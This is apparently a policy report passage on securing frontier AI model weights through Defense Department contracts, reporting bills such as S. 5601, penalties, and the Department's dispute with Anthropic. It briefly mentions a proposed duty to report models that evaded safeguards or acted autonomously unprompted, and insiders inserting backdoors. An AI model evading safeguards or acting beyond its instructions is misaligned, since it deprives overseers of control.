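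This argument is probably reasonable for a lab asked to set up government cost accounting for a $2 million commitment. It is less convincing as a reason to omit security requirements. Google already had a subsidiary for public-sector sales, Anthropic had worked through a cleared company, and OpenAI has advertised for staff to run classified facilities. These labs were willing to meet demanding rules for the government's copy of a model. They would be more likely to object to rules for the systems they use to train models and serve all their other customers.

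An other transaction agreement (OTA) may protect a lab's original weights better than an ordinary contract. The standard clauses do not cover those weights, so omitting the clauses removes almost none of their protection and mainly endangers the government's own information. An OTA gives the agreements officer the freedom to restrict access to the weights and adjust the controls as attacks change. The lab's engineers can also help write workable terms before anyone signs, which is harder under the formal competition rules for ordinary contracts.

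The opposing argument is that security will be among the first things officials give up. A negotiator can see immediately whether a model works and whether the lab signed on time, but a theft may happen years later or never be discovered. NSPM-11 has since increased the pressure by directing agencies to make frontier models available without delay. Altman called OpenAI's February deal "definitely rushed". An official who asks for strict controls on the training cluster must offer something in return, perhaps more money or looser terms elsewhere.

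No public document shows the Department trading away a security term in its talks with a lab. The known disputes were about how the military may use the models, but they show that the Department is willing to lose a major supplier over a term it considers essential. It could insist as firmly on terms to prevent theft, and it has the most bargaining power before a lab's model becomes hard to replace.

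Negotiating every security term from scratch would also waste some of the time an OTA is supposed to save. The Department's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, because the parties can argue about everything. A short set of security terms that agreements officers cannot drop on their own would speed up the talks and make the result depend less on one official's experience. The rest of the agreement could stay as flexible as it is now.

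### Terms to insist on

An OTA with a frontier lab needs the same core terms as an ordinary contract. These terms should bind the company that holds the original weights, limit access to those weights and bulk copying of them, and extend to suppliers that hold a copy. An official should also insist that the agreement name the controls for the government's controlled unclassified information (CUI), the edition of the standard, and the systems those controls cover.

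- **Incidents:** The lab reports any suspected theft of weights within a fixed number of hours, even if the thief took no government information.
- **Inspection:** The Department may test the systems that hold the weights, starting with the first payment, whether or not GAO has access to the lab's records.
- **Later recipients:** Any company to which the Department later gives the model accepts matching security terms.
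- **Payment:** The lab receives part of the money only after it passes a security test.
- **Production:** The agreement makes that test part of "successful completion", and the security terms carry over to any follow-on award.
- **Withdrawal:** If either side ends the agreement, the lab returns or destroys government information and keeps protecting the weights for a stated period.
- **New rules:** The lab adopts the section 1513 framework within a set time after the Department issues it, and the agreement says who pays.
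- **Amendments:** Both sides keep one complete, current text, and a senior official must approve in writing any change that weakens security.

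## Reporting, inspection and penalties

A lab can promise these protections without providing them. The government already inspects cleared facilities, scores the security of contractors' computer systems, requires reports of break-ins, and can sue companies that lie to get paid. But these checks mostly concern classified material and government information, not a lab's commercial weights. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the largest AI contractors to report on the security of their models and weights, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

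### Security reviews and the loss of a clearance

DCSA reviews the security of the facilities it has cleared. It decides how often to visit and usually gives notice, though it may arrive unannounced. A cleared company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that it has done so and dealt with any problems it found.

After a review, DCSA rates the facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Reviewers talk to employees, look at how the company handles classified material, and check a lot of documents. For example, guidance from DCSA (2026) requires an insider-threat official appointed before July 2025 to have proof of completing an earlier training course or an equivalent company program. A reviewer can check this proof quickly, but it doesn't show whether the official would notice an engineer copying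 files.

DCSA can invalidate the facility clearance of a company with serious problems. Until the company fixes those problems, it can't receive new classified material except what it needs to finish essential contracts. DCSA can also revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, which would end a lab's classified business.

A DCSA review covers any classified copy of a model that the lab keeps in its own approved space, but not the original weights on the commercial training cluster. The penalties would not make those weights any safer either. Outsiders learn little from the process because DCSA does not normally publish a company's rating.

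### Scores for computer systems

Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) must score their own systems against NIST SP 800-171. A system that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. For most unmet requirements, contractors subtract one, three or five points depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. They enter the score in a Defense Department database that contracting officers check before awarding a contract.

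CMMC uses the same scoring for Level 2. A company needs at least 88 points for conditional status and must then close the remaining gaps within 180 days. In a self-assessment, the company's own staff decide whether it has met each requirement. In an outside assessment, an accredited private firm examines documents, interviews staff and tests the controls. Since the July 2026 suspension, program managers can require only the self-assessment.

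As with a CMMC status, a perfect score for the network that holds CUI does not cover the training cluster.

### The 72-hour report

The defense contract clause on cyber incidents, DFARS 252.204-7012, gives a contractor 72 hours from discovery to report an incident that affects covered defense information or a system that holds it. The contractor must then search for other compromised computers and data, save images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Department of Defense access for a forensic investigation if it asks.

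The duty to report depends on where the break-in happens. If an intruder copies a lab's commercial weights from a cluster that holds no covered defense information, the clause does not require a report, even if the Department uses the same model. The clause also defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks, so a recorder hidden in a conference room would not count.

The 72-hour reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. Google found Ding's earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one, and the deadline would not have shortened that delay.

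### Termination

The Department can decline to extend an agreement, withhold a payment if the terms allow it, or end the agreement. Its treatment of Anthropic suggests it is willing to use this power against a leading lab. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, the government moved to end certain contracts with the company and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk during the dispute over military use of its AI. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging retaliation.

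The threat to drop a lab for poor security is more credible when the Department has other suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists the eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks. With that many, the Department could drop one and still have frontier models to use.

Terminating a lab's agreement is a clumsy way to protect model weights, because the weights stay on the same servers while any security duties in the agreement may end. Withholding a payment gives the lab more reason to fix the problem.

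### False Claims Act suits

The False Claims Act lets the government sue a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Act can apply to an OTA because it is not limited to ordinary procurement contracts.

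The Justice Department has used the Act against defense contractors and universities over their cybersecurity. It announced these settlements in 2025:

| Company | Announced | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March | $4.6 million | It reported a much higher security score than it had earned |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May | $8.4 million | An internal development system used for defense work lacked required controls |
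| Aero Turbine and its investor, Gallant Capital | July | $1.75 million | Aero Turbine lacked required controls, and the companies gave a foreign software firm access to sensitive files |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September | $875,000 | A research lab lacked antivirus software, and the reported score did not describe a real system |

MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

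None of these cases involved stolen model weights. The Raytheon case is closest to a lab's situation because it involved an internal system that engineers used to develop products. But the contracts required specific controls on that system, while a lab's agreement may require none on its training cluster. If a lab never promised to protect its weights and said nothing false about them, poor protection alone would not violate the Act.

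Suppose an agreement requires a second person to approve every bulk copy of the weights, and the lab bills the Department while knowing that engineers routinely skip the approval. Because the promise is specific, an engineer who saw this could bring a case without waiting for an inspector.

The false statement must also be material, meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government keeps paying in full despite knowing of a violation, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Officials who receive a bad security report and do nothing could therefore weaken a later lawsuit.

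The size of the contract also limits the deterrent. If the Department had paid a lab the $1,999,998 it committed at signing and a court treated the whole amount as a loss, triple damages would be about $6 million, roughly 8% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. If it had paid the full $200 million, triple damages could reach $600 million.

### What S. 5601 would require

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days after enactment to issue reporting rules for large AI contractors. According to the bill text quoted by Vincent, the aim is to protect the Department's systems, missions and supply chains from risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors".

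That wording makes the contractor's own security the subject of the report. According to Vincent and The Vanguard USA, a covered company would have to tell the Department about:

- how it vets its staff, deals with insider threats and controls access
- how it secures its supply chain and prevents theft of its models and weights or tampering with them
- who has access to model weights and training
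- known or suspected espionage, theft, sabotage and unauthorized access
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions

The company would submit this information with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.

A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report an acute risk to national security, such as a theft of model weights. The Secretary would then have seven days from receiving that report to inform the House and Senate Armed Services committees. For a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior, the company would have seven days to report from when it found the problem to be material.

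The notification system grew out of Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced in June. Defense One (2026) reported that her earlier bill also set deadlines of three days for reporting security breaches and seven for concerning model behavior. The text published by GovInfo applies to any company that develops or provides a frontier model under a covered contract. The first incident it lists is theft of, or unauthorized access to, model weights.

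S. 5601 would require labs to report on their security but would not require specific protections. For example, a lab would have to report how it vets engineers who handle model weights, but it could comply by reporting that it runs only an ordinary background check. The Secretary would also issue guidance on reducing insider threats, which companies would not have to follow.

A House bill from June would require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, including theft of weights, to the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The requirement would apply whether or not a developer has defense contracts.

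| Rule | Status | Deadline | Would a theft of commercial weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | In force | 72 hours | Only if it affected covered defense information or a system that held it |
| S. 5601 | Introduced September 2026 | 72 hours | Yes, at a covered contractor |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced June 2026 | Seven days | Yes, for models that Commerce designates |

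The rules under S. 5601 would have to specify whether "models" includes those the Department has not bought. Including them fits the bill's stated aim better, since weak security practices at a contractor endanger all its models. A lab could still argue that an unreleased research model poses no risk to military systems.

### Whether the bill would cover the four labs

To be covered, a company must have, or be seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also meet the research spending threshold of $1 billion over three years, or use a model from a company that does.

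OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI almost certainly meet the research spending threshold, which works out to about $333 million a year. Spending by affiliated companies counts, so a lab could not avoid the bill's requirements by signing contracts through a small subsidiary that does no research.

The contract test is harder to apply because each lab's 2025 award has a ceiling of $200 million, twice the threshold, but the Department committed just under $2 million to each lab at signing, about 2% of the threshold. OpenAI's separate $3.5 million award from Cyber Command would bring its total to about $5.5 million.

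| How the Department counts the 2025 awards | Result |
|---|---|
| By the ceiling | All four labs pass |
| By the money committed at signing | None passes on these awards |
| Excluding OTAs | None passes on these awards |

The bill's description of the contracts as "worth" $100 million doesn't settle whether to count their ceiling or only the money committed. Federal procurement rules have traditionally measured such thresholds by the most the government might pay, including options, which favors counting the ceiling. The bill's purpose also favors that reading, since press accounts cite the four awards as examples of the business it targets, and it would miss all four if only committed money counted.

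Other transaction agreements (OTAs) raise a separate problem because they are not legally procurement contracts. Congress avoided this problem in section 1513 by adding "or other agreement". If S. 5601 refers only to contracts, a lab could argue that its 2025 award doesn't count, whatever its value. The sponsors could prevent both arguments by adding one sentence that says ceilings, options and OTAs count.

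Later deals could also bring a lab over the threshold. The Department has not published values for the May 2026 agreements. A lab that bid for a $100 million production award would be covered before the award was made. Anthropic's position is the least certain because the Department has excluded it. S. 5601 would not require reports from Anthropic if it has no qualifying agreement and seeks no new one.

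The bill would also cover some companies that can't supply the most important facts. For example, a software firm with a $100 million defense contract might run its product on another company's model and not know how many of the developer's engineers could copy the weights. The Secretary's rules would have to require such firms to get this information from the developer, or let the developer send it directly to the Department.

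### Senator Banks's letter

Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and White House budget director Russell Vought on October 7. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that a malicious insider could reveal how the military uses AI, steal model weights or insert a backdoor into software the Department relies on. He acknowledged that the leading labs have their own security programs but doubted that private companies could handle the threat alone.

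He wanted the Pentagon to ask the labs which assets they consider most sensitive, who can reach them, and how they defend against foreign intelligence services. The Pentagon would then assess the gaps and estimate the cost of closing them. He also asked for a staff briefing on which Pentagon offices are responsible for addressing the problem and what additional money or people they need.

The letter is a request, so it imposes no new duty on any company. Hegseth could collect much of this information without waiting for S. 5601, either through the partnerships that NSPM-11 offers or as a condition of the next award. Labs could refuse, but those that want more defense business would have a reason to answer.

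Banks cited Linwei Ding's January conviction for economic espionage as support, although the judge had thrown it out in August. The letter did not identify any new spying at the labs that work with the military.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

A reporting duty is most likely to become law through the defense authorization act, because Congress passes one every year. In an interview clip, Fox described bipartisan language that Banks had worked on for the defense bill. The language would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats.

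The published House proposals are weaker or aimed at the Defense Department itself. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a department program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Jackson of Texas proposes guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. The guidance would identify the jobs and systems that need extra protection and cover vetting, access controls and monitoring, but the amendment explicitly makes it voluntary for contractors. It is unclear whether the amendment became part of the bill that the House passed in July.

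The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill also focuses on the Department. The bill would create a central repository of incident reports as part of its rules for autonomous weapons and AI, require security standards for AI agents, and offer small businesses grants toward CMMC Level 2 certification. The summary's section on cybersecurity and AI does not mention a duty for AI contractors to report on their own security. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists sections on OTA reporting and on foreign influence over defense contractors, which could help the Department learn who its suppliers are.

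Banks and Senator Adam Schiff also filed an amendment on cooperation against foreign threats and AI security risks, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate never passed the committee's bill, because Democrats objected to the level of defense spending and to the conflict with Iran.

Congress had no final version by early December. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that House and Senate staff had been reconciling the two bills since September and that floor action was unlikely before December. Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill to be settled together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that negotiators had not agreed on spending totals as a December 11 shutdown deadline approached.

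A reporting duty for labs could still enter the bill's final text, but lawmakers also want to use the limited space for other AI issues. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to use the bill to tighten export controls on AI chips. S. 5601 was still a separate bill, which the Senate had sent to its Armed Services Committee. If Congress leaves S. 5601 out of the larger bill, Gillibrand could reintroduce it in January, when her party will have the majority.

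A reporting duty written into law would also give Congress a more reliable source of information than its own requests. Defense Daily reported that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work and to coordinate with it on those requests. S. 5601 would require the Secretary to tell the two committees about the most serious incidents without being asked.

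### Whether reports would make the weights safer

The obvious objection to S. 5601 is that labs would describe their own security. MORSECORP reported a score 246 points higher than the one its consultant gave it, and the Department could accept that score without inspecting anything. A lab could likewise submit a polished account of its access controls every 90 days while its engineers worked around them. Neither Vincent nor The Vanguard USA mentions a provision for inspections.

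The reporting deadlines have a related weakness, because a company can report only what it discovers. A lab that kept few logs would find fewer thefts and might look safer than a lab that searched hard. Officials could therefore treat a year without reported incidents as good news only if the lab showed that it could detect them.

Some of the reporting the bill requires would be useful, however. The number of people who can copy a model's weights directly affects the risk of theft, and officials may not currently know that number for any lab. If the invented lab reported 300 such people in January and 340 in April, the Department could ask why the number was rising. If a rival with a similar model gave only 60 people this access, officials would have a good argument for demanding a cut in the next contract.

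Written reports also make lying riskier. MORSECORP had to pay because it gave the government a specific number that was wrong. A knowingly false report about model weights could be a crime, and it could support a False Claims Act suit if it helped the lab get paid. Several people at a lab would know whether the reported controls existed, and the Act would give each of them a financial reason to come forward.

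These measures would not help if a lab truthfully reported weak security and the Department accepted it. The bill would give officials the facts they need to insist on better protection, but they could do so only through a contract. They would also need to test some of the lab's claims. An inspector could pick ten recent bulk transfers from the lab's logs and ask to see the approval for each, or give a specialist an ordinary engineer's account and see whether the specialist could reach the model weights.

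The labs may soon have outside auditors who could do such work. On December 3, the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia would each hire one by December 31 to monitor model safety under a voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced commitments do not mention theft of weights, but a defense contract could pay for testing that as well.

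The Department would also have to guard the reports. A file listing who can access the weights at every major lab, and where each lab's defenses are weakest, would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The Department could reduce this risk by collecting only the number of people with access and their job types, and leaving the names at the lab for inspectors to examine.

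## Whether contracts can stand in for security legislation

S. 5601 would apply to a lab only through its defense business, and no bill close to passage in Congress would set minimum security standards for every frontier lab. Meanwhile, the Department of Defense can write security terms into its next agreement. How well such terms can substitute for a law depends on which labs have government business and how much the labs want it.

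### The case for contracts

The Department can change its contracts without asking Congress. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He could issue a similar memo requiring contracts to limit how many people may copy a purchased model's weights. Each lab would still have to agree, but talks could start the next day. By comparison, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it in July and were still arguing over the text in December.

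Contracts can also be more specific than statutes. A statute usually leaves the details to an agency, which may take years to write its rules. A contract can name the training cluster, the controls and the inspector, and a lab that has agreed to them has little reason to fight them in court.

Federal purchasing has changed a whole market before. In 1964, Congress told the General Services Administration to set safety standards for the cars it bought. Carmakers soon made several of the required features, such as padded dashboards, standard for all customers, although the government bought only a tiny share of their cars. In 1966, Congress passed a safety law for all new cars, and the first standards under that law drew on the agency's earlier ones.

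Carmakers had a good reason to build all their cars to the government's requirements, since building one version of a car is cheaper than building two. A lab can more easily keep the government's copy of a model on a separate network and leave everything else unchanged. But the lab trains the original model only once, so a defense contract that covered the original weights would also protect the model that all its other customers use.

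### What $200 million can buy

Each lab's 2025 award is capped at $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. The labs' revenue has grown so fast that this sum matters less each quarter.

| Lab and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | About $9 billion | About 1.1% |
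| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | About 0.3% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | About 0.15% |

The third row doubles the $16.3 billion that Anthropic reported for the half-year in its stock market filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The fourth row quadruples the quarterly figure of $16.8 billion from thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to the prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

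These percentages overstate the Department's commitment because they use the contract ceiling. The $1,999,998 it committed to Anthropic at signing equals about 0.01% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The cost of strong security is much less certain. A small supplier's quote for CMMC Level 2 gives little idea of what SL5 would cost a frontier lab. But by a rough calculation, a contract of this size would pay for little security. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to thezvi. At that margin, $100 million of defense work a year would earn it $11 million, enough to employ 22 security engineers at an assumed cost of $500,000 each. If it spent more than that solely to satisfy the contract, it would lose money on the work.

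Lost research time could cost far more than paying engineers. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is ready, or roughly $100 million a day. If tighter controls left that computing idle for two days a year, Anthropic would waste about twice the defense award's yearly ceiling.

Anthropic can afford better security, since thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion. It also has its own reasons to protect its model weights, so a contract only has to pay for measures the company would not otherwise take. But the contracts offer too little money to persuade a lab that thinks the extra protection would slow it down.

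### Leverage other than money

Labs have put more effort into government work than its revenue would justify. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before DCSA granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025, it also received approval for its models to handle the more sensitive unclassified government data in the cloud. Both came before the $200 million award. The company may have wanted influence over how the military uses AI, or a reputation for reliability that would help it sell to banks and hospitals.

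This is the best evidence that access can lead a lab to accept demanding rules. But those rules did not cover Anthropic's original weights, and stricter controls on those weights would affect many more of its employees.

Sharing threat intelligence could work well as a reward for better security. Threatening to withhold it is weak leverage, because failing to warn a careless lab about Chinese hackers would make the theft the Department wants to prevent more likely. The Department could more credibly threaten to keep a lab's model off its classified networks, now that it has several suppliers.

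The government can put the most pressure on a lab by influencing its other customers. When the Department bans a supplier, its contractors must stop using that supplier's products in their defense work, and some may drop them altogether to be safe. The Department used this power against Anthropic in 2026.

### The Anthropic dispute

In the fall of 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, on the GenAI.mil portal. The Department told the company to remove all its restrictions on the model's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

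On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced a ban on defense contractors doing any business with it.

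The Department then relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Department, 2–1, September 25 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

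In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had set out to make an example of a critic. She noted that Hegseth had not called Claude unsafe or insecure at the February meeting, and that the Department had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can inspect. She also said the Department was still free to choose its own suppliers.

The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now use the label against any contractor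 that enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

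### What the dispute means for bargaining over security

The Department used its leverage to remove limits on how it could use Claude, not to improve how Anthropic protected the model. In a November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, was still complaining that the company's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Thayer (2026), who supports the Department, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. A lab could have ended up in the same dispute, or avoided it by accepting the Department's terms, regardless of how good its security was.

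The pressure also failed to make Anthropic drop either restriction. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that it still claims to have lost billions. But it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest in history. If a lab can survive a ban of this kind, losing a single contract is unlikely to force it to rebuild its training cluster.

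A different lab might have given in. Anthropic had made the two restrictions part of its public identity and would have had trouble explaining a retreat to its staff and customers. A demand to guard the weights better would be much easier to accept, because every lab already says it wants to prevent theft. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about how a lab would respond to a security demand, but somewhat better evidence about what happens when the two sides fail to agree.

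When they failed, the Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic. Any security terms in those contracts probably ended too, unless the parties had agreed to keep those terms in force. Anthropic went on training new models, including Mythos, which interests the government because it is very good at finding software flaws. The Department therefore lost its contractual leverage over a lab whose newest model it had strong reasons to want protected.

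The Department might one day try to use the supply-chain law against a lab that guards its weights badly. The law covers sabotage by "any person", and a foreign agent who reached a poorly defended training cluster could sabotage the models the military buys. The threat of a ban would worry a lab more than losing $100 million a year. But a ban would also end the contracts that contain the security terms, so the threat could help only while the lab still hoped to avoid a ban.

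The Washington ruling may also make labs more cautious about signing defense contracts. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reasoning, the government could call a software company a risk merely because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. NSPM-11 adds an instruction to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct against its policies. A lab with many commercial customers might decide that defense work is not worth the risk, and then no contract would govern its security.

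### Labs that contracts miss

Meta was not among the four labs that received awards in 2025 and is not on the published list of companies that signed in May 2026. A startup still training its first model may have nothing to sell the Department, though its weights could be as valuable as an established lab's. Anthropic was forced out of the Department's supply chain, and other labs could choose to leave when their agreements expire.

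Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so neither a contract nor a law can prevent their theft. Security terms could still protect the model from tampering before release, but only if the contract is signed by then. They could also protect the training methods for as long as the developer keeps those secret.

A lab not covered by contracts accounts for more of the total risk as security at the other labs improves. Suppose five labs have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 41%. Contracts that cut the risk to 1% at four of the labs would lower that chance to about 13.5%, with most of the remaining risk coming from the fifth lab. A law that achieved the same reduction at all five would lower it to 4.9%.

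The numbers are invented and probably overstate the benefit of contracts, because thieves don't choose their targets at random. A foreign service that found four labs well defended would concentrate on the fifth. Contracts would still do some good if the fifth lab's model were a year behind the others.

### RAND's comparison with other industries

Mitch and colleagues examined how the United States gets private companies to adopt security standards in other fields. They count seven regimes, although their table lists eight:

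- chemical plants that terrorists might attack or rob
- the electric grid
- nuclear power
- health records
- payment cards
- contractors' classified work, under the program that the NISPOM rule implements
- defense information on contractors' unclassified systems, under DFARS 252.204-7012
- cloud services for federal agencies, under FedRAMP

The rules for classified work, defense information and federal cloud services apply only to companies that do business with the government or its contractors. The rules for chemical plants, the grid, nuclear power and health records are backed by legislation. The card industry, by contrast, wrote the payment card standard itself and enforces it through private contracts. Shops comply because few can afford to stop taking cards. A lab that gets less than 1% of its revenue from the government could give up its government contracts much more easily.

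The study found that a successful regime needs four things: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. Defense contracts with frontier labs are currently weak on the first three. The Department has too few experienced agreements officers, has not published the AI security framework that section 1513 requires, and has suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Its penalties are stronger, but they apply only when a lab breaks a promise it has made.

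Mitch and colleagues then rated four ways of improving security at AI labs.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Government approval of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
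| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The study does not recommend one approach for all circumstances. Policymakers who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe may have good reason to choose mandatory standards, while those who consider the risk less severe might prefer certification or voluntary cooperation. The study's ratings are judgments informed by case studies and interviews. It also warns against copying the older regimes, because politics shaped many of their features.

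The approach in the second row is also more ambitious than the contracts the Department signs now. The government would approve the developer itself, at one of three levels, after an outside assessment, and could withdraw its approval. Today's contracts therefore probably deserve a lower security rating than "medium". The interviews ended in March 2025, before the four labs received their awards, so the study could not reflect how little those awards would be worth to them.

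### The bills and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would cover far more developers than defense contracts do. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23 would apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, even if the company has no revenue. These companies would have to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, including unauthorized access to model weights, within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, and the largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization.

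The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, so ten days of penalties could equal the maximum yearly value of a 2025 defense award. But the bill appears to let developers set their own level of everyday security in their frameworks. A lab could comply by honestly describing modest protections, whereas a contract could require it to meet a particular standard.

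Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review models for dangerous capabilities, so a lab could pass without showing how it protects its weights. If a review showed that a model was more dangerous than the lab had thought, the lab would have more reason to protect it, but the review would not require it to.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill from June 2025, would require the NSA to write a playbook for defending advanced AI against foreign spies and thieves. Like the guidance that the NSA must already write under section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, the playbook would not bind companies.

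The six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 promised to hire outside auditors and strengthen their internal controls. The accord has no legal force, but it includes two labs that current defense contracts do not cover: Meta, which has no known defense agreement of this kind, and Anthropic, which the Department has banned.

| Instrument | Reach | Force | Permanence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
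| Defense contract or OTA | Labs that sell to the Department | Binding on what the lab has promised | Until it ends or the parties change it | Low; the government redacts much of the text |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | All developers above the computing threshold | Binding duties, with fines and emergency orders | Until Congress changes it | High for frameworks, lower for incident reports |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of the advanced models it covers | Compulsory reviews of capabilities | Until Congress changes it | Probably low, because the NSA would do the reviews |
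| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Any lab that wants the advice | None on companies | The duty to write it lasts until Congress changes it | Mixed; some of the advice could be classified |
| White House accord | Six companies | None in law | As long as the signers choose | Depends on what companies and auditors publish |

A well-drafted contract could already require a named lab to limit bulk copying of its weights, which none of the bills would do. Of the bills, the FRONTIER Act would come closest to covering every lab that matters. A lawmaker who wanted both broad coverage and a security requirement could add a minimum security standard to the act, but the industry would probably resist this more than a duty to report.

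Statutes tend to last longer than arrangements made by the executive branch alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order, published a respected investigation of a breach at Microsoft in 2024. The department disbanded the board in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which operates under a statute, has investigated accidents since the 1960s. But Congress can also let a statute lapse, as it did in 2023 with the legal authority for the chemical plant program.

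### The debate over regulating by contract

Governments have long used their purchasing power to change private conduct, and scholars disagree about whether they should. Christopher McCrudden defends the practice in *Buying Social Justice* (2007), a history of its use against discrimination. In June 1941, President Roosevelt ordered agencies to include a ban on racial discrimination in their defense contracts. Congress did not extend a ban to private employers in general until 1964. For those 23 years, the contract rule was the main federal protection many workers had, though officials enforced it weakly.

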